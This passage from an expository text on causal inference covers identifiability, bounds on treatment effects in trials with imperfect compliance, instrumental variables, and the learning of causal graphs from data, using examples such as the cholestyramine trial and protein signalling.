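When identifiability is judged from the graph alone, adding an arrow or arc between existing variables never makes an unidentifiable effect identifiable. Arrows permit influences without requiring them, so every model that fits the original graph also fits the enlarged one, including any two models that proved the effect unidentifiable. Pearl gave the same result in terms of derivations, noting that extra arrows remove independencies, so any derivation that works in the enlarged graph also works in the original. In linear models, however, adding an arrow into the treatment from a suitable measured variable can make the effect identifiable, because the method relies on that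 influence being present.

Measuring another variable can make an effect identifiable, and it never makes an identifiable effect unidentifiable. In *What Should We Measure Next?*, Väänänen, Cui and colleagues (2026) worked out which single added variable would make an unidentifiable effect identifiable. They consider replacing an arrow with a measured intermediate variable, or an arc with a measured common cause, in each case assuming that no hidden cause affects the new variable. If a hidden cause links the third count and the yield, their conditions imply that the investigators could measure either that cause or whatever carries the fumigant's direct effect to the oats.

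If the fumigant lingers, the extra variable to measure must be an intermediate one, perhaps the chemical residue in the soil. Expanding one arc is not enough, since X also reaches Z₃ through Z₁. Here, though, all three arcs come from last year's population, so someone who found old soil records could remove them together. In other graphs no single measurement is enough, such as when X has two children that both influence the outcome and each shares its own hidden cause with X.

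An experiment on a different variable may also identify an effect. Pearl's example is the effect of cholesterol on heart disease. Investigators can't set a person's cholesterol directly, but they can randomise diets. This identifies the effect if diet affects the heart only through cholesterol and nothing confounds cholesterol and heart disease. If something does confound them, a measured variable between the two may still make the effect identifiable.

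### Data that arrive in pieces

Huang and Valtorta's proof assumes that the measured variables were all recorded on the same plots or people. In *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (November 2026), Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash proved that the do-calculus is incomplete when the data may be any collection of separate distributions.

Their counterexample has four measured variables, whose letters are unrelated to those in the eelworm example. A hidden cause influences X and Z, X influences W, and Z influences T. One study records X and Z, another X and T, and a third Z and W. The task is to find how often each pair of values of W and T occurs, although no study recorded both variables. It involves no intervention.

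The data do determine the answer. Pick a value w and a value t. Since W depends on Z only through X,

P(z, w) = Σ_x P(w|x) P(x, z) for every value of z.

The unknowns here are the numbers P(w|x), and the equations may have many solutions. Take any solution and call its numbers b_x. The quantity we want is Σ_x P(w|x) P(x, t), so compute Σ_x b_x P(x, t) instead. Because T depends on X only through Z, P(x, t) equals Σ_z P(t|z) P(x, z), and therefore

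Σ_x b_x P(x, t) = Σ_z P(t|z) Σ_x b_x P(x, z) = Σ_z P(t|z) P(z, w).

The right-hand side no longer contains the b_x, so every solution, including the true one, gives the same P(w, t), even when the data can't determine P(w|x).

Kivva and colleagues then showed that no derivation by the rules can reach this answer. Suppose each variable takes two equally likely values, and measure the association between two variables as twice the share of people in whom they agree, minus one. If X and Z agree in 60% of people, their association is 0.2. If X and T agree in 55%, and so do Z and W, those associations are both 0.1. In the models that the proof uses, the association between W and T is

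0.1 × 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.05,

so W and T agree in 52.5% of people. The trouble comes when X and Z are unrelated. The formula then reads 0 × 0 / 0, although the answer is obvious, since W and T must be unrelated too.

A derivation by the rules yields a single expression, built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, that must hold in every model that fits the graph. Any such expression that equals the ratio whenever X and Z are associated has a zero denominator when they are not. So no expression holds in every model, and no derivation exists.

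This limits what the rules can express, but an investigator can still get the answer by solving the equations directly or treating the unrelated case separately. Sampling error is a bigger problem in practice. With 1,000 people in each study, each estimated association has a standard error of about 0.03, so if the true association between X and Z were 0.02, the estimated ratio would be useless.

Kivva and colleagues point out that nobody had formally defined completeness of the do-calculus for identification problems in general. Under their definition, the do-calculus is still complete when all the measured variables come from one joint distribution. It is also complete when the data come from experiments that each fix every variable outside some set and measure every variable in it, including for effects within subgroups. The fumigant formula and the failures described above therefore still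 hold, because the investigators recorded the treatment, the three counts and the yield on the same plots. If they had taken the counts from one sample of plots and the yields from another, failing to find a derivation would no longer prove that the effect was unidentifiable. Nobody yet has a complete method for such data.

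## Drug trials with imperfect compliance and bounds on an effect

When a graph contains a hedge, the data cannot determine the effect, but they may still limit it to a range. In the example with two coins, the records alone showed that between a quarter and three quarters of patients would recover under treatment. Bounds are the lowest and highest values of an effect that fit both the data and the assumptions. They can be especially informative in randomised trials where some patients do not take their assigned treatment.

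### Who took the cholestyramine

Cholestyramine is a drug that lowers cholesterol. In one trial, researchers randomly assigned 165 people to the drug and 172 to a placebo. Pearl analysed the results in *Causality*, counting a patient as responding if their cholesterol fell by at least 28 units. Nobody in the placebo group took the drug, but 38.8% of the drug group did not take it either. (In fact patients took varying amounts, and Pearl drew the line near the middle of the range.)

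In the drug group 54.6% of patients responded, against 8.1% in the placebo group. Because patients were assigned at random, this difference of 46.5 percentage points is a sound estimate of the effect of being assigned to the drug. If the drug works, however, the difference understates its effect on people who take it. Comparing everyone who took the drug with everyone who did not gives 66 points, but this comparison is confounded because people who take their medicine differ from those who don't, as the Coronary Drug Project showed.

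Let Z be the assignment, X the drug actually taken and Y the response. The graph is Z → X → Y, with a dashed arc between X and Y for whatever influences both compliance and response. Z is an instrument, like the draft lottery number mentioned earlier. It influences X, and two omissions from the graph make it useful:

- No arrow runs from Z to Y, so the assignment affects the response only through the drug. A placebo helps to ensure this, because patients cannot tell which group they are in. Economists call this the exclusion restriction.
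- No arc touches Z, because researchers assigned patients at random.

The effect of X on Y is still not identifiable, because a bidirected arc joins X to its child Y. The trial provides no data on how the patients who did not take the drug would have responded to it. Chickering and Pearl (1996) note in *A Clinician's Tool for Analyzing Non-compliance* that even an infinite number of patients would not solve the problem.

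### Sixteen kinds of patient

Balke and Pearl (2013), in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, a paper first presented in 1994, found the bounds by classifying patients according to what they would do and how they would respond. Richardson and Robins (2010), in *Analysis of the Binary Instrumental Variable Model*, give the types convenient names. By compliance, a patient is one of four things:

- a never-taker, who would not take the drug in either group
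- a complier, who would take it only if assigned to it
- a defier, who would take it only if assigned to the placebo
- an always-taker, who would take it in either group.

There are also four response types. Some patients would never respond, some would respond only with the drug (helped), some only without it (hurt), and some either way. However complicated the hidden causes are, they can affect the trial only by determining which of the 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of compliance and response type each patient belongs to.

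The trial reports eight frequencies, four for each group, and each is a sum over four combinations:

| What happened | Placebo group | Drug group |
|---|---|---|
| No drug, no response | 0.919: never-takers and compliers who never respond or are helped | 0.315: never-takers and defiers who never respond or are helped |
| No drug, response | 0.081: never-takers and compliers who are hurt or always respond | 0.073: never-takers and defiers who are hurt or always respond |
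| Drug, no response | 0: defiers and always-takers who never respond or are hurt | 0.139: compliers and always-takers who never respond or are hurt |
| Drug, response | 0: defiers and always-takers who are helped or always respond | 0.473: compliers and always-takers who are helped or always respond |

Both columns depend on the same sixteen shares, because random assignment gives the two groups the same mix of patients. The shares add up to 1, which leaves 15 free numbers. The frequencies in each column also add up to 1, so the trial supplies only 6 independent frequencies. Many different mixes of patients therefore fit the data exactly.

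The drug's effect on the whole population is the share of patients it helps minus the share it hurts. The bounds are the smallest and largest values this difference can take when no share is negative and the shares reproduce the observed frequencies. The effect and the frequencies are all sums or differences of the unknown shares, so finding the bounds is a linear programming problem, which computers solve routinely. Balke and Pearl solved it with symbols instead of numbers. Their upper bound is the smallest of eight expressions in the observed frequencies, and their lower bound is the largest of eight others.

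If everyone in the cholestyramine trial took the drug, the 47.3% who took it and responded would still respond, and the 13.9% who took it and did not respond would still not respond. The other 38.8%, who did not take it, might all respond or all fail to, so the response rate would be between 47.3% and 86.1%. If nobody took the drug, the rate would be 8.1%, as in the placebo group. The effect therefore lies between 0.473 − 0.081 = 0.392 and 0.861 − 0.081 = 0.780.

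Richardson, Hudgens and colleagues (2014), in *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects*, give the same interval. (Amy Richardson is a different person from Thomas Richardson, who writes with Robins.) They quote Pearl's conclusion that the experimenter "can categorically state" that the drug, given to everyone, would raise the response rate by at least 39.2 percentage points. They add that this figure ignores sampling error. With groups of this size, the lower bound has a standard error of about 4 points, so a cautious reader might put it nearer 31, which is still a clear benefit.

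Chickering and Pearl's program gives a clinician a probability distribution for the effect instead of an interval. The clinician supplies prior probabilities for the sizes of the subpopulations, and the program combines them with the trial data. As with the Bayesian physician's two models, enrolling more patients would not determine where the effect lies within the interval, so the answer would still depend on the prior.

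### What decides the width

The cholestyramine interval is 38.8 percentage points wide, which equals the share of the drug group that did not take the drug. More generally, if there are no defiers, the width is 1 minus the share of compliers, because the trial has no data on never-takers with the drug or always-takers without it.

Bounds on an effect can be narrow and still include zero. In the 1980s Alfred Sommer and his colleagues gave vitamin A to children in randomly chosen Sumatran villages and not in others. Of the 12,094 children in the chosen villages, 80% received the vitamin. In those villages 46 children died, or 3.8 per 1,000, against 74 of 11,588 in the others, or 6.4 per 1,000. Balke and Pearl's method puts the effect of the vitamin on survival between −19.5 and 0.5 percentage points, an interval only 20 points wide. The upper end is low because the vitamin could at most prevent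 the few deaths that would happen without it. The lower end is the case in which the vitamin would have killed every child in the chosen villages who did not receive it.

Nobody believes the vitamin kills children who would otherwise survive, and assuming that it never does narrows the bounds greatly. The effect in the untreated fifth then cannot be negative, and the interval becomes 2.6 to 5.4 lives saved per 1,000 children. The narrowing comes entirely from this assumption, since the trial data are unchanged.

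Weak instruments leave wide intervals. Richardson and Robins use data from an experiment by McDonald, Hiu and Tierney, in which some doctors received a card asking them to remind patients about flu shots. Among patients whose doctors got the card, 31% had the shot, against 19% of the others. Their outcome is staying out of hospital. The results for the three trials, in percentage points, are:

| Trial | Rise in the share taking the treatment | Effect if everyone took it, compared with no one |
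|---|---|---|
| Cholestyramine | 61 | 39 to 78 |
| Vitamin A | 80 | −19.5 to 0.5 |
| Flu reminder | 12 | −64 to 24 |

Recording more about the patients can also narrow the interval. Amy Richardson and colleagues explain that any effect that fits the fuller records also fits the records without the extra details, so those details can only rule out values.

### Manski's bounds

The econometrician Charles Manski made bounds a general approach to research. According to *Bounds Estimation*, a textbook chapter, he argues that econometricians too readily make assumptions that nobody should find credible. He prefers to start with the weakest assumptions and see how much each additional one narrows the bounds.

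Without an instrument, the interval for a treatment's average effect on an outcome between 0 and 1 always has width 1. James Robins in 1989 and Manski in 1990 derived this interval independently. The drug group's records alone from the cholestyramine trial would not show how the takers would have done without the drug, and the interval would run from −0.212 to 0.788. Such an interval always includes zero, so it cannot show whether a treatment helps, but it excludes half of the values that were possible beforehand.

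Amy Richardson and colleagues use an invented example from Robins to show how one more assumption can narrow the bounds on an effect. Of 2,000 patients with HIV, 1,400 choose to take the drug AZT and 600 do not, and 500 die in each group. The death rate is 48 points lower among those who took the drug, but without further assumptions, the drug's effect could be anywhere from a 70-point reduction in the death rate to a 30-point increase. If the patients who chose AZT were sicker, so that they would have been at least as likely to die as the others with or without the drug, then AZT must lower the death rate by at least the observed 48 points.

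That assumption might be wrong, so an investigator can also calculate how large the bias in the simple comparison would have to be to cancel the apparent benefit of AZT. Suppose a hidden condition changes the risk of death by the same amount with and without AZT. The bias is then that amount multiplied by the difference in how common the condition is in the two groups. This product would have to be about 0.48. For example, the condition could raise the risk by 80 percentage points and be 60 percentage points rarer among the AZT patients. Cornfield and his colleagues made this kind of argument about smoking.

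Manski also derived bounds that use an instrument. These bounds assume only that each treatment, if given to everybody, would produce the same average outcome in both assigned groups. Balke and Pearl assume that the entire mix of sixteen types is the same in both groups, which random assignment also justifies. When there are no defiers, the two methods give the same interval, as they do for cholestyramine. Otherwise, Balke and Pearl's interval can be much narrower.

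Balke and Pearl illustrate this with an imaginary lawsuit. The makers of an antacid, PeptAid, post free samples to 10% of the households in the city of Stress, California. Within a month, 50% of the people who take PeptAid develop ulcers, against 26% of those who don't. Ulcers are also more common among people who received a sample (81% against 36%). Manski's bounds for the effect of PeptAid on the ulcer rate are −36 and +1 percentage points, so the drug could either prevent or cause ulcers. Balke and Pearl's bounds are −23 and −15, so PeptAid protects people on average. PeptAid looked harmful because people with stomach pain were more likely to take it.

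The plaintiff in the story received a sample of PeptAid, took it and developed an ulcer. The same linear programming shows that at most 7% of people with this history would have had ulcers if they had not taken PeptAid, so he wins the case. Average effects could not settle the case because a treatment can prevent ulcers overall and still have caused nearly all the ulcers in one identifiable group.

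### The effect among compliers

Investigators often report a single number instead of an interval. In 1994 Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist showed that ruling out defiers is enough to identify the average effect among compliers. The argument is short. Assignment does not change whether never-takers and always-takers get the drug, so under the exclusion restriction it does not change their outcomes either. Any difference in response between the two groups must come from the compliers, and it equals their share multiplied by the drug's average effect on them. Dividing by their share, which is the difference in how many take the drug, gives

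(P(Y = 1|Z = 1) − P(Y = 1|Z = 0)) / (P(X = 1|Z = 1) − P(X = 1|Z = 0)).

The instrumental-variable estimate is the effect of assigning or encouraging people to take a treatment, divided by the resulting change in the share who take it. For cholestyramine this is 0.465/0.612, or 76 percentage points. For vitamin A it is 3.2 lives saved per 1,000 children, and for the flu shot it is a 12.5-point fall in the share of patients who went to hospital.

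Economists had long used this ratio in linear models, where it is Cov(Z, Y)/Cov(Z, X). Pearl shows that it then equals β, the effect of X on everyone, because random assignment makes Z unrelated to the disturbance in the equation for Y. This result depends on the linear equation's assumption that the drug has the same effect on each patient. Without that assumption, or a similar one about how the effect varies, the ratio applies only to compliers.

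Defiers can make the ratio misleading. Suppose that 30% of patients are compliers, whom a drug helps by 10 points on average, and 10% are defiers, whom it helps by 40. The response rate is then 1 point lower in the drug group than in the other group (0.3 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = −1), and the share taking the drug is 20 points higher. The ratio is −5 points, although the drug benefits both kinds of patient. In the PeptAid story the ratio is −1.36. A difference between two probabilities can't be below −1, so both compliers and defiers must be present.

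The trial design sometimes excludes defiers. Nobody in the cholestyramine placebo group could get the drug, so that trial had no defiers. In the flu experiment, a defier would be a patient who skipped the shot because of the reminder but would otherwise have had it. Richardson and Robins found that at least 0.05% of patients must be defiers to fit the data exactly, a discrepancy small enough to be chance. But if defiers are possible, they could make up as much as 19% of patients, and the data are then compatible with the flu shot having no effect on compliers. The data rule out zero effect only if the share of defiers is small.

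The effect among compliers is useful to someone deciding whether to keep sending the same cards to doctors, because the compliers are the patients whose behaviour the cards change. It is also useful to a doctor whose patients resemble the people who took cholestyramine when offered it. But a patient who wants to know whether the drug would work for them cannot tell in advance whether they are a complier. Pearl calls the compliers a "transient" segment of the population, and a more insistent reminder would produce a different set. Amy Richardson and colleagues add that more people may accept a treatment once a trial has shown that it works. Robins and Sander Greenland argued that the effect on everyone matters more if patients in the trial could later be persuaded to take the drug.

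The two figures measure different things, and it is easy to report both. The 76 points for cholestyramine apply to the 61% who took it, and the interval of 39 to 78 is wide because the trial revealed little about the rest. Applying the 76 points to everybody requires assuming that the drug would work just as well for people who would not take it. Those people may have stopped because of side effects or because the drug wasn't helping them.

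### How data can refute an instrument

All these results depend on the instrument being valid, and Pearl found a way in which data can sometimes show that it is not. Consider patients who don't take the drug. Those in the placebo group who don't respond must be people who fail to respond without the drug. Those in the drug group who do respond must be people who respond without it. Nobody can be both kinds of person, and random assignment gives both groups the same mix, so the two shares cannot add up to more than 1:

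P(Y = 0, X = 0|Z = 0) + P(Y = 1, X = 0|Z = 1) ≤ 1.

The same reasoning works with the two groups exchanged, and also for patients who do take the drug. When all the variables are yes-or-no, this gives four instrumental inequalities.

Suppose patients in a trial know which group they are in. Nobody in the control group gets the drug, and 70% of its patients fail to respond. In the treatment group, half the patients refuse the drug and go on a strict diet instead, and 40% of the whole group both refuse the drug and respond. The sum is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, which violates the limit of 1. So at least 10% of patients would respond in the treatment group but not in the control group, despite taking no drug in either, which cannot happen with a valid instrument. If the researchers assigned patients at random, the assignment must have affected the response in some way other than through the drug.

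The cholestyramine trial barely passes this test. The sum for patients without the drug is 0.919 + 0.073 = 0.992, and two more responses among the 64 non-takers would have raised it above 1. Under the assumptions, only about 1% of compliers would have responded without the drug, compared with 19% of never-takers. The never-takers may really have been that different, but a simpler explanation is that some of them took part of the dose and benefited from it, since Pearl's cut-off counts anyone below the middle of the range as taking nothing.

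That would undermine the figure of 76 points for the effect among compliers more than the interval. The interval uses the responses of the patients who took the drug and of the placebo group, but not those of the non-takers, while the effect among compliers uses all three. If the non-takers would have responded at the placebo rate of 8.1% without any drug, so would the compliers, and the effect among compliers would be 77.3 − 8.1, or about 69 points.

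Passing the test does not confirm that an instrument is valid. For yes-or-no variables, any data that satisfy all four inequalities fit some model in which the instrument is valid. Richardson and Robins showed that the test can detect a direct effect of assignment on never-takers or always-takers, but not on compliers or defiers. For example, suppose a useless drug comes with a leaflet that persuades people to eat better. Everyone takes what they are assigned, and 60% of the drug group respond, compared with 20% of the control group. All four inequalities hold, and the interval for the drug's effect shrinks to a single value of 40 percentage points, even though the leaflet causes the entire difference.

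### The same effect seen through different records

Whether an effect can be identified, bounded usefully, or bounded only within a range too wide to help depends on which variables were recorded as well as on the causal structure. Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026) built a set of tests on this idea in *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*. They simulate an artificial population once, with a known treatment effect, and then give an estimation program different parts of the same records. One version includes the common cause of treatment and outcome, so the program can adjust for it. Others hide the common cause but include an intermediate variable that meets the front-door criterion, a randomised instrument, or two imperfect measurements of the common cause. Another version hides the common cause and includes none of these.

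They tested causal foundation models, which are neural networks trained on many simulated data sets to estimate an effect directly from a new one. No model was best in every version, and their ranking varied considerably. A more traditional method was competitive with them and beat several. It used a general-purpose prediction program to estimate the quantities in a formula already derived for that version, such as the ratio for an instrument. It also gave the most accurate estimates of upper and lower bounds.

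The simulations avoid one of the difficulties in the drug trials. To give every version the same correct answer, Jung and colleagues made the treatment effect the same for all people with the same recorded characteristics, whatever their compliance type. The effect among compliers is then also the effect for everyone else with the same characteristics. In a real trial these effects may differ, so a program that does well on the instrument version could still mislead a doctor about the 39% of patients who did not take their cholestyramine.

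## Protein signalling and learning the graph from data

In the cases so far, an investigator drew the graph from knowledge of the subject and then worked out which effects the data determined. Since the mid-1980s, researchers have also tried to learn the graph itself from the data. Pearl (2013) traces this work to three universities in *A Theory of Inferred Causation*, a chapter of *Causality*. Pearl and Tom Verma at UCLA built graphs from patterns of independence in the data. A team at Carnegie Mellon arrived at almost the same method. Researchers at Stanford gave prior probabilities to whole graphs and updated those probabilities with data.

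### Graphs that share a distribution

Fire → Smoke and Smoke → Fire fit the same table of frequencies, so independencies between two variables can never reveal the direction of an arrow. With three or more variables they sometimes can. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, call two graphs equivalent if each can produce every distribution that the other can. Graphs without hidden common causes are equivalent if and only if they have

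- the same links, meaning that the same pairs of variables have an arrow between them, in either direction, and
- the same unshielded colliders, meaning colliders whose two parents have no arrow between them.

Suppose B is linked to both A and C, but A and C are not linked to each other. There are four ways to draw the arrows. The chain A → B → C, the reversed chain A ← B ← C and the fork A ← B → C are equivalent, because Bayes' rule converts the probability tables for one into those for another, as it did for fire and smoke. In all three, A and C are independent given B. The fourth graph is the collider A → B ← C, as with Holmes's burglary, alarm and earthquake. It has different independencies, so records of the three variables can distinguish it from the other three graphs.

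If A and C also have an arrow between them, all six ways of drawing three arrows without a loop are equivalent, including the two graphs for the kidney stone figures.

The theorem holds because independencies reveal both features. Two linked variables stay associated whatever else we know, while two unlinked variables become independent once we know the parents of both. If A and C are both linked to B but not to each other, then B is a collider exactly when every set that makes A and C independent excludes B. *An Algorithm for Deciding if a Set of Observed Independencies* (2013) gives the other half of the proof, which shows that if two graphs have the same links and unshielded colliders, every unblocked path in one corresponds to an unblocked path in the other.

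### Recovering Pearl's lawn

A graph guarantees certain independencies, but the data may contain others if influences happen to cancel. Faithfulness is the assumption that every independence in the data follows from the graph by d-separation. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines at Carnegie Mellon used it in their PC algorithm, named after Peter and Clark. According to *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, the algorithm also assumes that there are no hidden common causes, and it can use any statistical test of independence.

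Suppose someone has unlimited records of the season, rain, sprinkler, wet grass and slipperiness on Pearl's lawn, but doesn't know which variables influence which. The algorithm for learning the graph from these records has four steps.

1. Link every pair of variables, which gives ten links.
2. Remove the link between any two variables that are independent, either on their own or given some of the others, and note which variables made them independent. Rain and sprinkler are independent given the season. Slipperiness is independent of season, rain and sprinkler given whether the grass is wet. The season is independent of wet grass given rain and sprinkler together. Five links remain.
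3. Find the unshielded colliders. Rain and sprinkler both have links to wet grass but not to each other, and it was the season, not the wet grass, that made them independent. Wet grass must therefore be a collider, with arrows from rain and sprinkler.
4. Direct any other link that would otherwise create a loop or a new unshielded collider. The arrow between wet grass and slipperiness must point to slipperiness. If it pointed the other way, wet grass would be a collider between rain and slipperiness, and step 3 would have found it.

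Only step 2 uses data, as *On the Sample Complexity of Causal Discovery* (2021) notes about Verma and Pearl's similar algorithm, and the other steps use only logic.

The season's links to rain and the sprinkler still have no direction, which leaves three possible graphs. The season may influence both, rain may influence the season, which influences the sprinkler, or the sprinkler may influence the season, which influences rain. Anybody who knows about weather can choose among these graphs, but the records alone are not enough to do so.

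The choice affects the answer to a causal question. Suppose that summer and winter each take up half the year. In summer, it rains on 20% of days and the sprinkler runs on 70%. In winter, it rains on 60% of days and the sprinkler runs on 10%. Within each season, the sprinkler runs independently of rain. The grass is wet with probability 0.9 if it rained or the sprinkler ran, and 0.1 otherwise, so it is wet on 90% of rainy days and 50% of other days. If rain influenced the season, its effect would be the difference between these rates, 40 percentage points. If the season influences rain, we have to adjust for season, which lowers the rate without rain to 42% and makes the effect 48 points. From the records alone, the effect could be either value, but we choose 48 because we know that rain does not change the season.

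### When some causes are hidden

Verma and Pearl also allowed for hidden common causes, which makes fewer arrows certain. They call one variable a genuine cause of another if the arrow appears in every model consistent with the data, including models with hidden variables. On the lawn, wet grass is a genuine cause of slipperiness. The records show slippery grass more often on rainy days. If a hidden factor made the grass both wet and slippery, and wetness had no effect on slipperiness, rain would wet the grass without making it slippery.

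The other arrows are less certain. A hidden common cause of rain and wet grass could replace the arrow between them, but only if rain influenced the season. We know from ordinary experience that it does not, which rules out this possibility too, so this knowledge settles several arrows.

Independencies can also reveal a hidden common cause. A seaside town might record whether each visitor had a voucher for ice cream, ate ice cream, had fair skin and got sunburnt, but not the temperature. Hot weather makes people both eat ice cream and burn. Vouchers are unrelated to sunburn, so ice cream must be a collider between them, and its link to sunburn has an arrowhead at ice cream. Fair skin is unrelated to eating ice cream, so the same link also has an arrowhead at sunburn. The two arrowheads make the link an arc, which indicates a hidden common cause. So under faithfulness, eating ice cream does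 not cause sunburn, and sunburn does not make people eat ice cream.

The method can still fail when the analysis omits a variable. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) gives a five-variable example in which omitting one makes Verma and Pearl's algorithm return an inconsistent model.

### The causal assumptions behind the method

Pearl thinks data can reveal causes, but he says in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning* (2014) that the structures these algorithms find come with weaker guarantees than a randomised experiment provides. The first guarantee, minimality, means that any other structure that fits the data is less specific, so it could also have fitted many other data sets and is harder to refute. The second, stability, is his name for faithfulness. It means that any other structure fits only because its influences have particular strengths, and that a slight change in conditions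 would spoil the fit.

This is consistent with the slogan "no causes in, no causes out", because the algorithm relies on causal assumptions. The lawn's records also fit a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables, if some of the influences cancel exactly, and the algorithm excludes that graph by assumption. It also assumes that a graph of causes produced the independencies. These assumptions concern how causes produce associations in general, so an investigator can make them without knowing anything about lawns.

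The same assumptions explain why learning graphs from data is compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem. Models with different intervention effects still fit the observational data about the lawn, but any model in which wetting the grass does not make it slippery violates faithfulness.

### Eleven molecules in an immune cell

Such a method would be useful to biologists, because the networks of influences in cells took decades of separate experiments to map. Proteins pass signals by attaching phosphate groups to one another. In *Causal Protein-Signaling Networks Derived from Multiparameter Single-Cell Data*, Sachs and colleagues (2005) tried to recover part of this network in human T cells, a kind of immune cell. They measured 11 molecules at once in each of thousands of cells, including nine proteins and two fatty molecules called phospholipids.

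The researchers treated the cells in nine ways. Some treatments stimulated the cells generally, and others activated or inhibited a particular molecule. Interventions show the direction of causation, which observational data often cannot do. If blocking X changes Y but blocking Y does not change X, the arrow runs from X to Y.

Sachs and colleagues scored whole graphs instead of testing independencies one by one. The score rewarded a good fit and penalised complexity. Their program searched for high-scoring graphs by changing one arrow at a time. They then kept the arrows that appeared in at least 85% of 500 high-scoring graphs. *Identifying significant edges in graphical models of molecular networks* calls that cut-off arbitrary.

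This procedure gave 17 arrows. Fifteen matched well-established connections, though one of these pointed the wrong way. Each of the other two had been reported at least once before, one in rat heart cells and the other in colon cancer cells. The procedure missed three established connections, probably because the cell contains feedback loops and the graphs could not include them.

Chance is very unlikely to produce such a match. Eleven molecules make 55 pairs, and 18 of these had an established connection. Seventeen pairs picked at random would include about 5.6 established connections on average, while the procedure found 15. The other two matches are weaker evidence, because Sachs and colleagues searched the literature for support after seeing the arrows.

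They also tested the graph by suppressing the protein Erk, which none of the original treatments had acted on directly. The graph had an arrow from Erk to the protein Akt, and it implied that changing Erk would not affect PKA, although Erk and PKA were correlated. When they suppressed one form of Erk, Erk1, the amount of active Akt fell and PKA did not change noticeably. Suppressing the other form, Erk2, had no effect on Akt, so the arrow from Erk to Akt was correct only for Erk1.

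With observational data from 1,200 cells, the procedure found only 10 links and could not determine the direction of any of them. Eight of the 10 matched known connections, and it missed 10 other known connections. Sachs and colleagues concluded that interventions were critical, especially for determining direction. The full data set had 5,400 cells, so the comparison is not quite fair. When they cut the full data set to 420 cells, accuracy also fell sharply, by 11 arrows. Still, sample size alone is unlikely to explain why the procedure found no directions in the observational data.

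The interventions relied on causal knowledge, since Sachs and colleagues had to know which molecule each drug acts on. Researchers still use these data to test new methods and still argue about them. *Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints* lists doubts about whether the drugs acted only on their intended targets, about feedback and hidden common causes, and about differences between the accepted network and the data. A method can therefore score lower for disagreeing with a network that is partly wrong.

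Larger experiments have not always repeated this success. *CausalBench* (2022) compared methods on more than 400,000 measurements from experiments that disturbed genes in single cells. Methods that used data from interventions did no better than methods that used only observational data. Methods based on causal theory also did no better than other methods, although results on simulated data had suggested otherwise. Interventions still carry information about causal direction, so the methods probably failed to extract it. Gene networks have feedback and unmeasured influences, which many simulations leave out.

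### Influences that cancel

Even without feedback or hidden causes, faithfulness can fail. Suppose exercise increases appetite, appetite increases weight, and exercise also reduces weight directly:

appetite = 0.5 × exercise + u₁, weight = −0.25 × exercise + 0.5 × appetite + u₂,

where exercise and the two disturbances are independent and have variance 1. The covariance of exercise and weight adds up the two routes, −0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0. The PC algorithm therefore removes the link between exercise and weight. Since they are independent without knowing appetite, it makes appetite a collider and draws an arrow from weight to appetite. Anyone who trusted the graph would expect a drug that suppresses appetite to have no effect on weight.

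Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines replied to this kind of worry by showing that exact cancellation has probability zero if the strengths of the influences come from any smooth distribution. But approximate cancellation causes the same problem when data are limited. If the direct effect were −0.20, exercise and weight would have a correlation of about 0.045. With 500 people, a standard test at the 5% level would miss this correlation about 83% of the time, and the algorithm would then reverse the arrow between appetite and weight. With 50,000 people, the test would detect it almost every time, but if the direct effect were −0.245, the test would again miss the correlation about 83% of the time.

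For any fixed model in which faithfulness holds, the algorithm's chance of error falls to zero as the sample grows. This is called pointwise consistency. The stronger property of uniform consistency requires one sample size that keeps the chance of error small for every model at once. In *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003) proved that no method can be uniformly consistent if it assumes only faithfulness and the causal Markov condition, the usual link between causes and independencies. Under those assumptions alone, an investigator therefore cannot say in advance how many records are enough. Spirtes and Scheines, who co-wrote the paper, had helped to develop the algorithms.

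To estimate how often near-cancellations would matter, Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, generated random graphs with ten variables, each linked to two others on average, and drew the strength of each influence uniformly between −1 and 1. In about 90% of the models, at least one correlation implied by the graph (possibly given other variables) was weaker than 0.01, which is roughly the sampling error with 10,000 records. With a threshold of 0.001, which corresponds to about a million records, the share was still about 70%.

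The danger depends on the shape of the graph. In a tree, only one route joins any two variables, so influences cannot cancel, and trouble arises only when a link is weak. Uhler and colleagues' formulas imply that at least 9% of ten-variable trees have a correlation below 0.01. For ten-variable rings, the figure is at least 37%. If one variable influences eight others and all eight influence a tenth, it is practically 100%. Excluding weak influences helps greatly with trees but hardly at all with graphs with many routes between the same variables.

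These percentages are not the error rates of real studies. A model counts as a problem if a single association is too weak, even if the algorithm would never test that association or the mistake would affect only one arrow. But Uhler and colleagues found only a slight improvement when they limited the check to associations that matter more directly to the algorithm. Real influences are also not spread evenly between −1 and 1. The problem would be worse if more of them were weak and milder if more were strong.

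This problem disappears if an investigator knows the order in which the variables influence one another. Someone who knows that exercise comes before appetite and appetite before weight can estimate how weight depends on exercise and appetite together. With enough data, this gives −0.25 for exercise and 0.5 for appetite, even though the total effect of exercise on weight is zero.

One reply was to assume strong faithfulness, meaning that every association the graph implies exceeds some minimum size. Uniform consistency is then possible for linear models with bell-shaped disturbances. But Spirtes and Zhang (2015), in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, accept that strong faithfulness may very often be false in many fields. Their own assumption concerns only sets of three variables that are all linked to one another, such as exercise,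 appetite and weight. Roughly, they assume that cancellation can weaken the association produced by a direct influence only down to a fixed share of that influence's strength, so only weak influences can go unnoticed.

This weaker assumption still allows a uniformly consistent method, though in a somewhat looser sense. Spirtes (2021), in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of non-Gaussian Causal Effects Under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, extends the approach to disturbances that aren't normally distributed, using an algorithm that sometimes returns "can't tell". For someone deciding whether to test an appetite drug, that result is more useful than a definite arrow in the wrong direction.

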